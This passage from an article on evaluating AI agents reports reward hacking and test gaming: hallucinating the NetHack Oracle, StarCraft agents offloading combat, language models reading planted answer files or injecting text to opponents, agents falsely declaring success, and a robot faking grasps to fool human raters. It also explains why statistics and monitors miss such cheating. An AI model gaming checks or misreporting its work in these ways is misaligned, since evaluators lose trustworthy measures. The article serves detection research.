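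Batra and colleagues wanted variety and were not testing for an exploit. If an evaluator had removed the limit to find out whether a robot was falling on purpose to end its episodes, the sliding would not have answered the question, because the old rule had made sliding impossible. The limit also helps training. Without it, a robot that walks well and then falls may spend the rest of the episode thrashing about, which makes its earlier steps look worse than they were. A new agent trained without the limit might therefore walk badly because it had a harder time learning.

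Running the existing robot without the limit avoids both problems. It shows what that robot does after a fall, such as whether it tries to get up, without letting it learn anything new.

### Continuing episodes that the agent would have ended

The most direct way to test a resignation is to make the agent play on. Developers of game-playing programs have done this for years, because programs that train against themselves save a lot of computation by resigning lost games. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, could not resign in 10 percent of its training games. The developers used these games to measure how often it would have resigned a game it could have won, and the software adjusted the resignation threshold to keep that rate below 5 percent.

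*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes a fixed resignation threshold for AlphaZero, a related program that plays chess. AlphaZero played 20 percent of its training games to the end. In the others, it resigned if its expected score was 5 percent or less. A draw counts as half a point, so even if the estimate is accurate, up to 10 percent of the games resigned at that threshold could have ended in draws.

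*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a stricter check. The software selects 20 percent of games in advance and never allows resignation in them, so the way a game develops cannot influence the choice. For each of a range of thresholds, it records when the program would have resigned and whether the program went on to win or draw, which would have made resigning a mistake. It accepts a threshold only if there are at least 100 of these would-be resignations and the true share of mistakes is, with 95 percent confidence, no higher than 2.5 percent. By the standard exact formula, meeting the confidence requirement takes at least 119 cases, even if none is a mistake. The observed share still rose above 2.5 percent at times during training.

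Braun leaves out games that reached the maximum length, because nobody knows how they would have ended. This is reasonable, but it could make resignation look safer than it is if long games are more likely to be drawn.

The same method works for other agents. The software can refuse the command to quit in a random fifth of episodes, note the step and let the agent continue. The agent will rarely recover if it resigns only hopeless games, but many of the continued episodes will go well if it has been quitting good games to save time or protect its median score. Some agents may react badly to the refusal, for example by repeating the same command, so the evaluator should watch a few of these episodes before trusting the result.

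In board games, an evaluator can also check whether a resigned position was really lost. For the games that Gemini 3.1 Pro resigned in XiangqiBench, the evaluator could analyse the final positions with a strong Xiangqi program. If a position was lost, the resignation was sound. If not, letting Gemini play on would show whether it could have avoided losing. A model that resigns winnable positions but loses them anyway when it plays on is misjudging them, though resigning has little effect on its results.

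#### How often models would stop too soon

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked such decisions without interrupting any episodes. They recorded complete runs by five language models on tasks such as solving Sokoban puzzles, repairing software and managing a warehouse. They then replayed each run up to each turn and asked the same model how much more of its budget it would need, or whether success had become impossible. They could compare each answer with what happened in the rest of the recorded run.

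| Model | "Impossible" during runs that succeeded, as a share of checks | Failed runs in which it answered "impossible" at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.2% | 62 of 169 (37%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.8% | 123 of 221 (56%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.3% | 101 of 183 (55%) |
| Qwen3 235B | 4.9% | 140 of 306 (46%) |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 6.6% | 124 of 215 (58%) |

The middle column counts individual checks rather than runs, and one false alarm is enough to end a run. Stopping at the first "impossible" would have reduced success rates by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. With ten independent checks per run, a 6.6 percent error rate would end about half of all successful runs too soon. The much smaller reduction suggests that the false alarms were concentrated in a few runs.

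These models more often made the opposite mistake. In runs that eventually failed, they still considered success possible more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget. However, Lin and colleagues asked the models for a judgement at every turn, so the results do not show how often the models would quit without being asked.

### Ruling out other explanations

A real difference can have an innocent cause. Agent B from the first section, which killed monsters near the entrance until the 5,000-step limit, might have been farming, building up strength before a descent, or unable to find the stairs. Each explanation predicts different results.

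| Test | Farming | Sensible caution | Weak play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the limit to 20,000 steps | Stays near the entrance | Descends once the hero is strong | Stays near the entrance |
| Start the hero next to the stairs | Ignores them | Returns to them later | Descends more often |
| Stop awarding points for monsters and train a new agent | Stops fighting near the entrance | Still fights, then descends | Still fails to find the stairs |

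The longer limit distinguishes caution from the other two explanations, and the hero's starting position then distinguishes farming from weak play. Giving an agent help with the task, such as the working routes that Gemini 3.7 Flash received in BABA-Bench, is often a good test for weak play.

A fault in the interface is a fourth possibility, and evaluators should check for it first because it is usually the easiest to test. They can write a short script that sends the commands for walking to the stairs and descending. If the script fails too, the problem is in the software. Rejected commands just before the agent changes its behaviour are also signs of an interface fault, as is an improvement after a correction to the instructions, which happened in XiangqiBench.

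More than one explanation may apply to the same pattern. For example, an agent may start farming because a faulty command prevents it from descending. Repairing the command and retesting the same agent would not be enough, because the agent may have learned to farm. The evaluator would need to train a new agent with the working command.

### What to publish beside a score

Readers can judge a score only if they know how the agent earned it and what the evaluators checked. The example below is a short report on agent B, with agent A as the comparison. Details not given in the first section are invented.

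| What to publish | Example |
|---|---|
| Number of episodes and training runs | 5 episodes from 1 training run |
| Starting conditions | Valkyrie; same five seeds as agent A |
| Limits and technical failures | 5,000 steps per episode; no crashes |
| Distribution of scores | Mean 1,000; lowest 980; highest 1,030 |
| Causes of ending | Step limit in all 5 |
| Length and depth | Mean length 5,000 steps; mean deepest level 1.6 |
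| Resources | Health never below 80 percent of full |
| Comparison group and why the evaluators chose it | Agent A, which evaluators had already watched; mean score 1,000; mean deepest level 8.6 |
| Every measure tested, with any correction | 4 measures; standard of 1.25 percent for each |
| Experiments, including those that found nothing | With a limit of 20,000 steps, no descent below level 2; with the hero next to the stairs, no change |
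| Recordings | All 5 episodes, with a log of every action |

For agents that can resign or declare themselves finished, the report should also include the share of those decisions that were wrong and how the evaluators checked them. For a large study, the report can include a random sample of recordings plus every episode that a detector flagged, instead of the full set, provided that it labels the two groups. If the study uses several starting conditions, the report should give the scores, depths and causes of ending separately for each.

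If a leaderboard has room for only two extra columns, depth and the most common cause of ending are good choices. Agents A and B have identical scores, but these columns would show "8.6, killed" for A and "1.6, step limit" for B.

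## Exploits that the statistics miss

A statistic can reveal an exploit only if the exploit changes what the statistic measures. An agent with normal statistics may therefore still be exploiting the game in a way that nobody thought to record.

Behavioural statistics inevitably miss some exploits because there are far more ways to play than possible summaries. An agent that chooses among eight moves for 5,000 steps can produce 8^5000 different sequences, a number with more than 4,500 digits. An evaluator who sorts episodes by length, depth, score and lowest health, with 100 bands for each, has only 100 million possible summaries. Most of the differences that a summary leaves out are harmless, such as passing a pillar on the left instead of the right, but a legitimate strategy and an exploit can also have the same summary.

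Dharna and colleagues give an example from Minecraft, where OpenAI researchers rewarded an agent for obtaining items such as a crafting table. The agent learned to click on an item in the recipe book and close the inventory too soon, which made the item appear in the inventory although the agent had not made it and could not use it. The reward software counted the item, so a tally of items obtained would have looked normal. The game's own record of crafting events would have revealed the exploit, as would the agent's stock of materials, which did not shrink.

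### Finding the Oracle by hallucinating

In NetHack, the Oracle is a character who lives on one of levels 5 to 9. One task in the NetHack Learning Environment gives an agent a reward of 50 for getting next to the Oracle and nothing before that. Earlier learning methods had made no real progress on this task without human demonstrations.

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) added a second reward. They showed the language model Llama 2 pairs of messages from the game, such as "The door opens", and asked which suggested more progress. They then trained a network to predict these preferences and used its output to reward agents of the same design as Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5, the 2021 competition entry. With both rewards, the agents completed the Oracle task in about 30 percent of episodes. Dharna and colleagues, describing the same result, give the figure as 40 percent.

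Yet the agents almost never went past the first level. They had learned a different route:

1. Survive near the entrance, for thousands of turns if necessary, until a yellow mold appears. This monster's body contains a hallucinogen.
2. Kill the mold and eat its corpse, so that the hero starts to hallucinate. Monsters now keep changing their appearance.
3. Stand next to another monster without attacking it.
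4. Wait until the monster happens to look like the Oracle. The software checks only what the neighbouring character looks like, so it declares the task complete.

Agents trained on the task reward alone did not discover this exploit. Adding the reward based on Llama's preferences encouraged cautious, competent play, which helped the agents survive long enough to discover it. Klissarov and colleagues call the result "misalignment by composition" because each reward alone leads to acceptable behaviour but the combination does not. Testing agents trained on each reward separately would therefore not have revealed the problem.

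The table compares what this route and the intended one would look like in the data.

| Statistic | Hallucinates the Oracle | Reaches the real Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | About 30% | Could be the same |
| Cause of ending | Task completed | Task completed |
| Episode length | Often thousands of turns | Could be the same |
| Hero's condition at the end | Alive | Alive |
| Dungeon level at the moment of success | Almost always 1 | 5 to 9 |
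| Hallucinating at the moment of success | Yes | No |
| Position of the real Oracle | Several levels below | Next to the hero |

The first four rows would raise no suspicion, but depth would, even as an average. If 30 percent of episodes end in success on level 5 or deeper and the others never leave level 1, the mean deepest level is at least 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2. A mean close to 1 is therefore impossible if the successes are real. But with a success rate of 1 percent, the minimum is only 1.04, and an evaluator could easily overlook the difference between 1.04 and 1. Recording the level at the moment of success avoids this problem.

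Checking depth would not catch an agent that hallucinated the Oracle on level 6, but logging hallucination would. NetHack displays this condition at the bottom of the screen, so it would have been easy to log, but few designers would have seen a reason to do so beforehand. Logging keypresses could also help. Pressing Enter changes the hallucinated appearances without using a turn, so the agent can wait safely beside a monster. A long run of keypresses just before success that did not advance the game's clock would look odd.

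Small changes in training can determine whether the exploit appears. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded their instructions to Llama without changing the meaning much, the resulting agents learned to go down and look for the real Oracle. The same rewording made no significant difference in a separate task where agents tried to maximise the game score. An evaluator comparing the two versions by score would have had no reason to expect such different behaviour in the Oracle task.

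The researchers also trained agents under a stricter rule, in which finding the Oracle counted only if the hero was not hallucinating. These agents still succeeded, though less often. The method could therefore learn the intended task, but hallucinating was an easier way to get the reward.

Score, depth and episode length would also hide how their agents treated pets. A NetHack hero starts with a pet that helps in fights. Agents trained on the game score killed it 99.4 percent of the time, because this earns points and stops the pet from killing monsters that the agent could kill for points. Agents trained only on Llama's preferences scored higher but killed the pet only 33.4 percent of the time, though this rate varied widely between training runs. Killing the pet breaks no rule, but most people would avoid it. A plot of dead pets, like the one from the 2021 competition, would show the difference.

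### Letting the built-in AI fight

The StarCraft agents that handed their units over to the game's built-in AI are harder to detect with statistics, because that AI played competently and produced nearly everything an evaluator would normally measure.

Jakob Foerster's team discovered the exploit only by looking at the agents' behaviour: the agents were running out of the area that the researchers' software controlled. The experiments did not use reward shaping (extra rewards for intermediate steps such as damaging an enemy), so the agents could not have been farming shields for damage points.

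Win rate, enemy losses and the health of the agents' units would all have looked like successful training. The detour might have lengthened battles slightly. The units' positions would have revealed the exploit, and so would a log of which program issued each command. An evaluator could also have written a script that walks every unit out of the area and does nothing else. If the script won as often as the trained agents, their win rate could not be evidence of fighting skill.

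Rewarding only the final goal, as Sutton and Barto advise for chess, does not prevent this kind of exploit, because the agents' side really did win. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers solved the problem by stopping the built-in AI from intervening at the boundary.

### Reading transcripts without the scoring records

Watching many episodes takes time, so evaluators may want a language model to read the records for them. Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *BenchShield*, using transcripts of agents doing computer tasks such as programming. The test did not cover game episodes or behavioural statistics, so its results apply to games only by analogy.

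The researchers gave Claude Opus 5 the task description, a transcript of the agent's run and the result, but no records from the scoring system. They sampled 40 runs and asked the model three times about each whether the agent had cheated. Only 36.4 percent of the answers were correct. The majority answer was wrong for 65 percent of the cheating runs and 62.5 percent of the honest ones. The sample probably contained 40 runs of each kind, since these percentages would then correspond to whole numbers of runs (26 and 25).

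Zheng and colleagues conclude that transcripts alone do not carry enough signal for reliable detection. But if half the runs were honest, guessing would be right about half the time. A result this far below half suggests that the transcripts contained clues that the model misinterpreted, perhaps because honest agents also open suspicious files and discuss them. Another model or better instructions might improve accuracy.

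The BenchShield software also records events outside the agent's view, such as which files reach the scoring program and where the final score comes from. With these records, it returned a verdict on 126 of 144 runs, and 121 of those verdicts (96 percent) were correct. Counting the 18 runs without a verdict as misses lowers the figure to 84 percent. The gap between 36 and 96 percent probably overstates the value of the extra records, because the two tests used different samples and different sets of possible answers.

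A log of an agent's actions can miss an exploit. In one case, an agent had to write a program that made a simulated two-legged robot walk, jump and run. The program changed the robot's file to reduce the mass of its parts almost to zero, so that nearly any movement would pass the physics checks. This change happened only when the scoring system ran the program, after the agent had finished. A step-by-step log that stopped when the agent finished would have contained only ordinary edits to a file that the agent was supposed to write.

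Statistics can also miss exploits that start late in a run. Across 419 exploits that the researchers' annotators identified, the median first attempt came 60 percent of the way through the run and the median first success came 76 percent of the way through, usually after legitimate work. If game-playing agents behave similarly, averages over a whole episode will mostly describe honest play. Comparing the last part of each episode with the rest would be more sensitive.

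### Planting exploits in games

Designers can reliably record the use of exploits they planted themselves. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) does this with TextArena, a collection of text games such as Wordle, Battleship and Tower of Hanoi. Hack-Verifiable TextArena gives the agent a simulated file system containing harmless files and planted exploits. The software raises a flag whenever the agent uses an exploit, so nobody has to interpret a transcript.

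The study tested 12 language models on 21 games, in runs of three games with memory carried over between games. The hack rate is the share of runs in which the model used the exploit at least once. The hack-free win rate is the share of games the model won among those in which it did not use the exploit.

| Planted exploit | Average hack rate | Lowest and highest hack rate | Average hack-free win rate |
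|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a file that contains the answer | 12.7% | 0% and 56.3% | 61.1% |
| Using a bug in the game's code | 34.8% | 8% and 50% | 55.8% |
| Reading the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0% and 60% | 46.0% |
| Adding text to what the opponent sees | 3.8% | 0% and 31.4% | 45.5% |

Each model played only 25 runs with a bug in the code, so small differences between models mean little. The gap between GPT-5.4's 28 percent and GPT-5.4 mini's 40 percent is only three runs.

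Ordinary statistics could easily miss these exploits. File operations do not count as game turns, so an agent can search the whole file system without lengthening the game. An agent that reads the answer to a Wordle puzzle and enters it immediately looks suspicious, but if it enters two plausible words first, it looks like a good player.

The hack-free win rate can also overstate a model's skill, because the games without hacks may be the easier ones. In a separate experiment with five models, hack rates generally rose as the games became harder, for instance when the number of guesses allowed in Wordle fell from six to two. Suppose a model can win 80 percent of easy games and 20 percent of hard ones without exploits, and plays five of each. Its expected win rate without exploits is 50 percent. If it uses an exploit in four of the hard games, its expected win rate in the other six is 70 percent.

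#### What planted exploits say about unplanned ones

A model's hack rate for one exploit does not predict its rate for another. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest hack rate for bugs in the code (8 percent) but by far the highest for adding text to what the opponent sees. A low rate on planted exploits is therefore weak evidence that a model would not use an unplanned one.

A clean result may also mean that the model did not find the exploit. Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 both read the Wordle answer in every run when the instructions told them where it was, but neither ever read it when they had to look for the file. A test with well-hidden files would have made both look trustworthy. A planted file with an obvious name may be much easier to find than a real flaw, and a model might recognise it as bait.

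Roth and colleagues also assume that the original games have no bugs of their own. If an agent exploits an unknown bug, the software counts the game as hack-free.

Planted exploits are more useful for testing an evaluator's other methods. Because the software records exactly which runs contain a hack, the evaluator can check how many of them the statistics would have caught. The evaluator can also use this detection rate to estimate how many unplanned exploits remain, provided that unplanned exploits are as easy to detect as planted ones. For example, if the statistics catch 15 of 20 planted exploits and also turn up 6 unplanned ones, the same rate would imply 8 unplanned exploits in total, with 2 still undiscovered. Designers can plant only exploits they have imagined, and nobody had imagined the hallucinated Oracle, so the assumption of equal detectability may not hold.

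### An accidental leak in CausalGame

In *CausalGame*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an unplanned exploit in a benchmark where agents design drones, test up to 200 of them, and submit a final design with a report explaining it. They noticed that some reports included information the agents seemed unlikely to have worked out themselves. The software had been revealing the name of the hidden scenario, and names such as "deployment_zone_trap_env_shift" reveal a lot about the scenario. Thirteen models repeated the name in 20 to 62 percent of their reports. In those trials, access to the name raised the drones' survival rate by an average of 18.5 percentage points.

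The survival rate could have revealed the leak earlier, because a score above the theoretical maximum always warrants investigation. With the leak, GLM-5.1's survival rate was 94 percent, although the researchers had calculated that the best possible designs would reach only 78 to 85 percent.

Two other anomalies would not show in average survival. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes spent its steps probing the software and never submitted a valid design. The researchers counted these runs as failures but left them out of the survival averages. In 39 other sessions, agents declared success although their designs fell clearly short of the required survival rate.

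### Selecting agents on the diagnostics

Diagnostics become less informative once developers use them to choose or train agents. Suppose 100 of 1,000 agents use an exploit, and developers discard every agent that the diagnostics flag. If the diagnostics catch 80 percent of the agents that use the exploit and wrongly flag 5 percent of the others, the remaining pool contains 20 agents that use the exploit and 855 that do not.

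The share of exploiting agents has fallen from 10 percent to 2.3 percent, but the 20 that remain look normal, so running the same diagnostics again will not find them. If the exploit raises scores, developers who then pick the ten highest scorers may pick only exploiting agents.

Training agents on a diagnostic makes it subject to Goodhart's law, just as the score is. If developers penalised agents for finding the Oracle on level 1, some agents might learn to look for the real Oracle, while others might learn to hallucinate it on level 5. The depth at which they succeeded would look normal in both cases.

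Dharna and colleagues describe a similar failure in a system meant to fill an archive with programming puzzles that required different combinations of skills. One language model wrote the puzzles and another labelled the skills. The first began to add comments listing skills that the code did not need, and the second copied them into its labels. The archive appeared varied, although many of the puzzles were simple and had little to do with their labels. The researchers solved this by showing the labelling model only the code.

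Human judgement can fail in the same way. In another example, people watched a simulated robot hand through a single camera and judged whether it was grasping an object. Their judgements served as the reward, and the robot learned to appear to grasp the object by placing its hand between the object and the camera. Watching play exposed the StarCraft exploit, but it is less reliable when agents learn from the viewers' judgements.

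Developers can reduce the problem by keeping some diagnostics out of training and selection. For example, they might use depth while developing an agent and check for hallucination only at the end. This works only if they do not keep adjusting the agent until it passes the final check. They can also measure the game's internal state, such as the real Oracle's position, which is harder for an agent to change than what appears on the screen.

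### Why behaviour does not show intent

Even a complete record of an agent's actions would not show why it took them. Suppose two agents open the file with the Wordle answer, one while exploring an unfamiliar system and the other in order to cheat. If both then enter the answer, their logs are identical, and so is every statistic calculated from them.

A person who ate a hallucinogen to "find" the Oracle, as the Motif agents did, would presumably know it was a trick. But an agent trained by trial and error may simply repeat actions that led to a reward. Its elaborate sequence of actions is evidence that training worked, but not that the agent understood what the researchers wanted and decided to evade it.

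Roth and colleagues argue that many hacks in their tests were deliberate, and offer two kinds of evidence. The first is that, in runs of ten Wordle games, a model that had hacked once almost always did so again. This makes an accident unlikely, but a model that can recall where it found the answer has a reason to look there again, whether or not it classifies this as cheating.

The second is the models' written reasoning, which is not a behavioural statistic. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude Sonnet 4.6 described a bug that let it place larger disks on smaller ones and said it would exploit it. That is much stronger evidence than a count of illegal moves. Other cases are less clear. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected one Wordle exploit because it broke the rules, but then investigated where the game stored the secret word. It may have thought this was allowed, since the standard instructions gave it access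 to the files and did not forbid reading them.

Changing the instructions helps separate these explanations. When Roth and colleagues explicitly forbade hacks and unintended behaviour, hack rates fell in all five models they tested but did not reach zero. Some of the earlier hacks may therefore have come from uncertainty about what was allowed. Uncertainty is a less convincing explanation for the remaining hacks, although a weak model can still trigger a bug by accident.

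Evaluators can reject a score without knowing whether the agent exploited the bug on purpose. If the hero never met the Oracle, the agent did not complete the task. Intent matters more when evaluators want to predict what the agent will do in another game, since an agent that found one bug by accident may not look for others.
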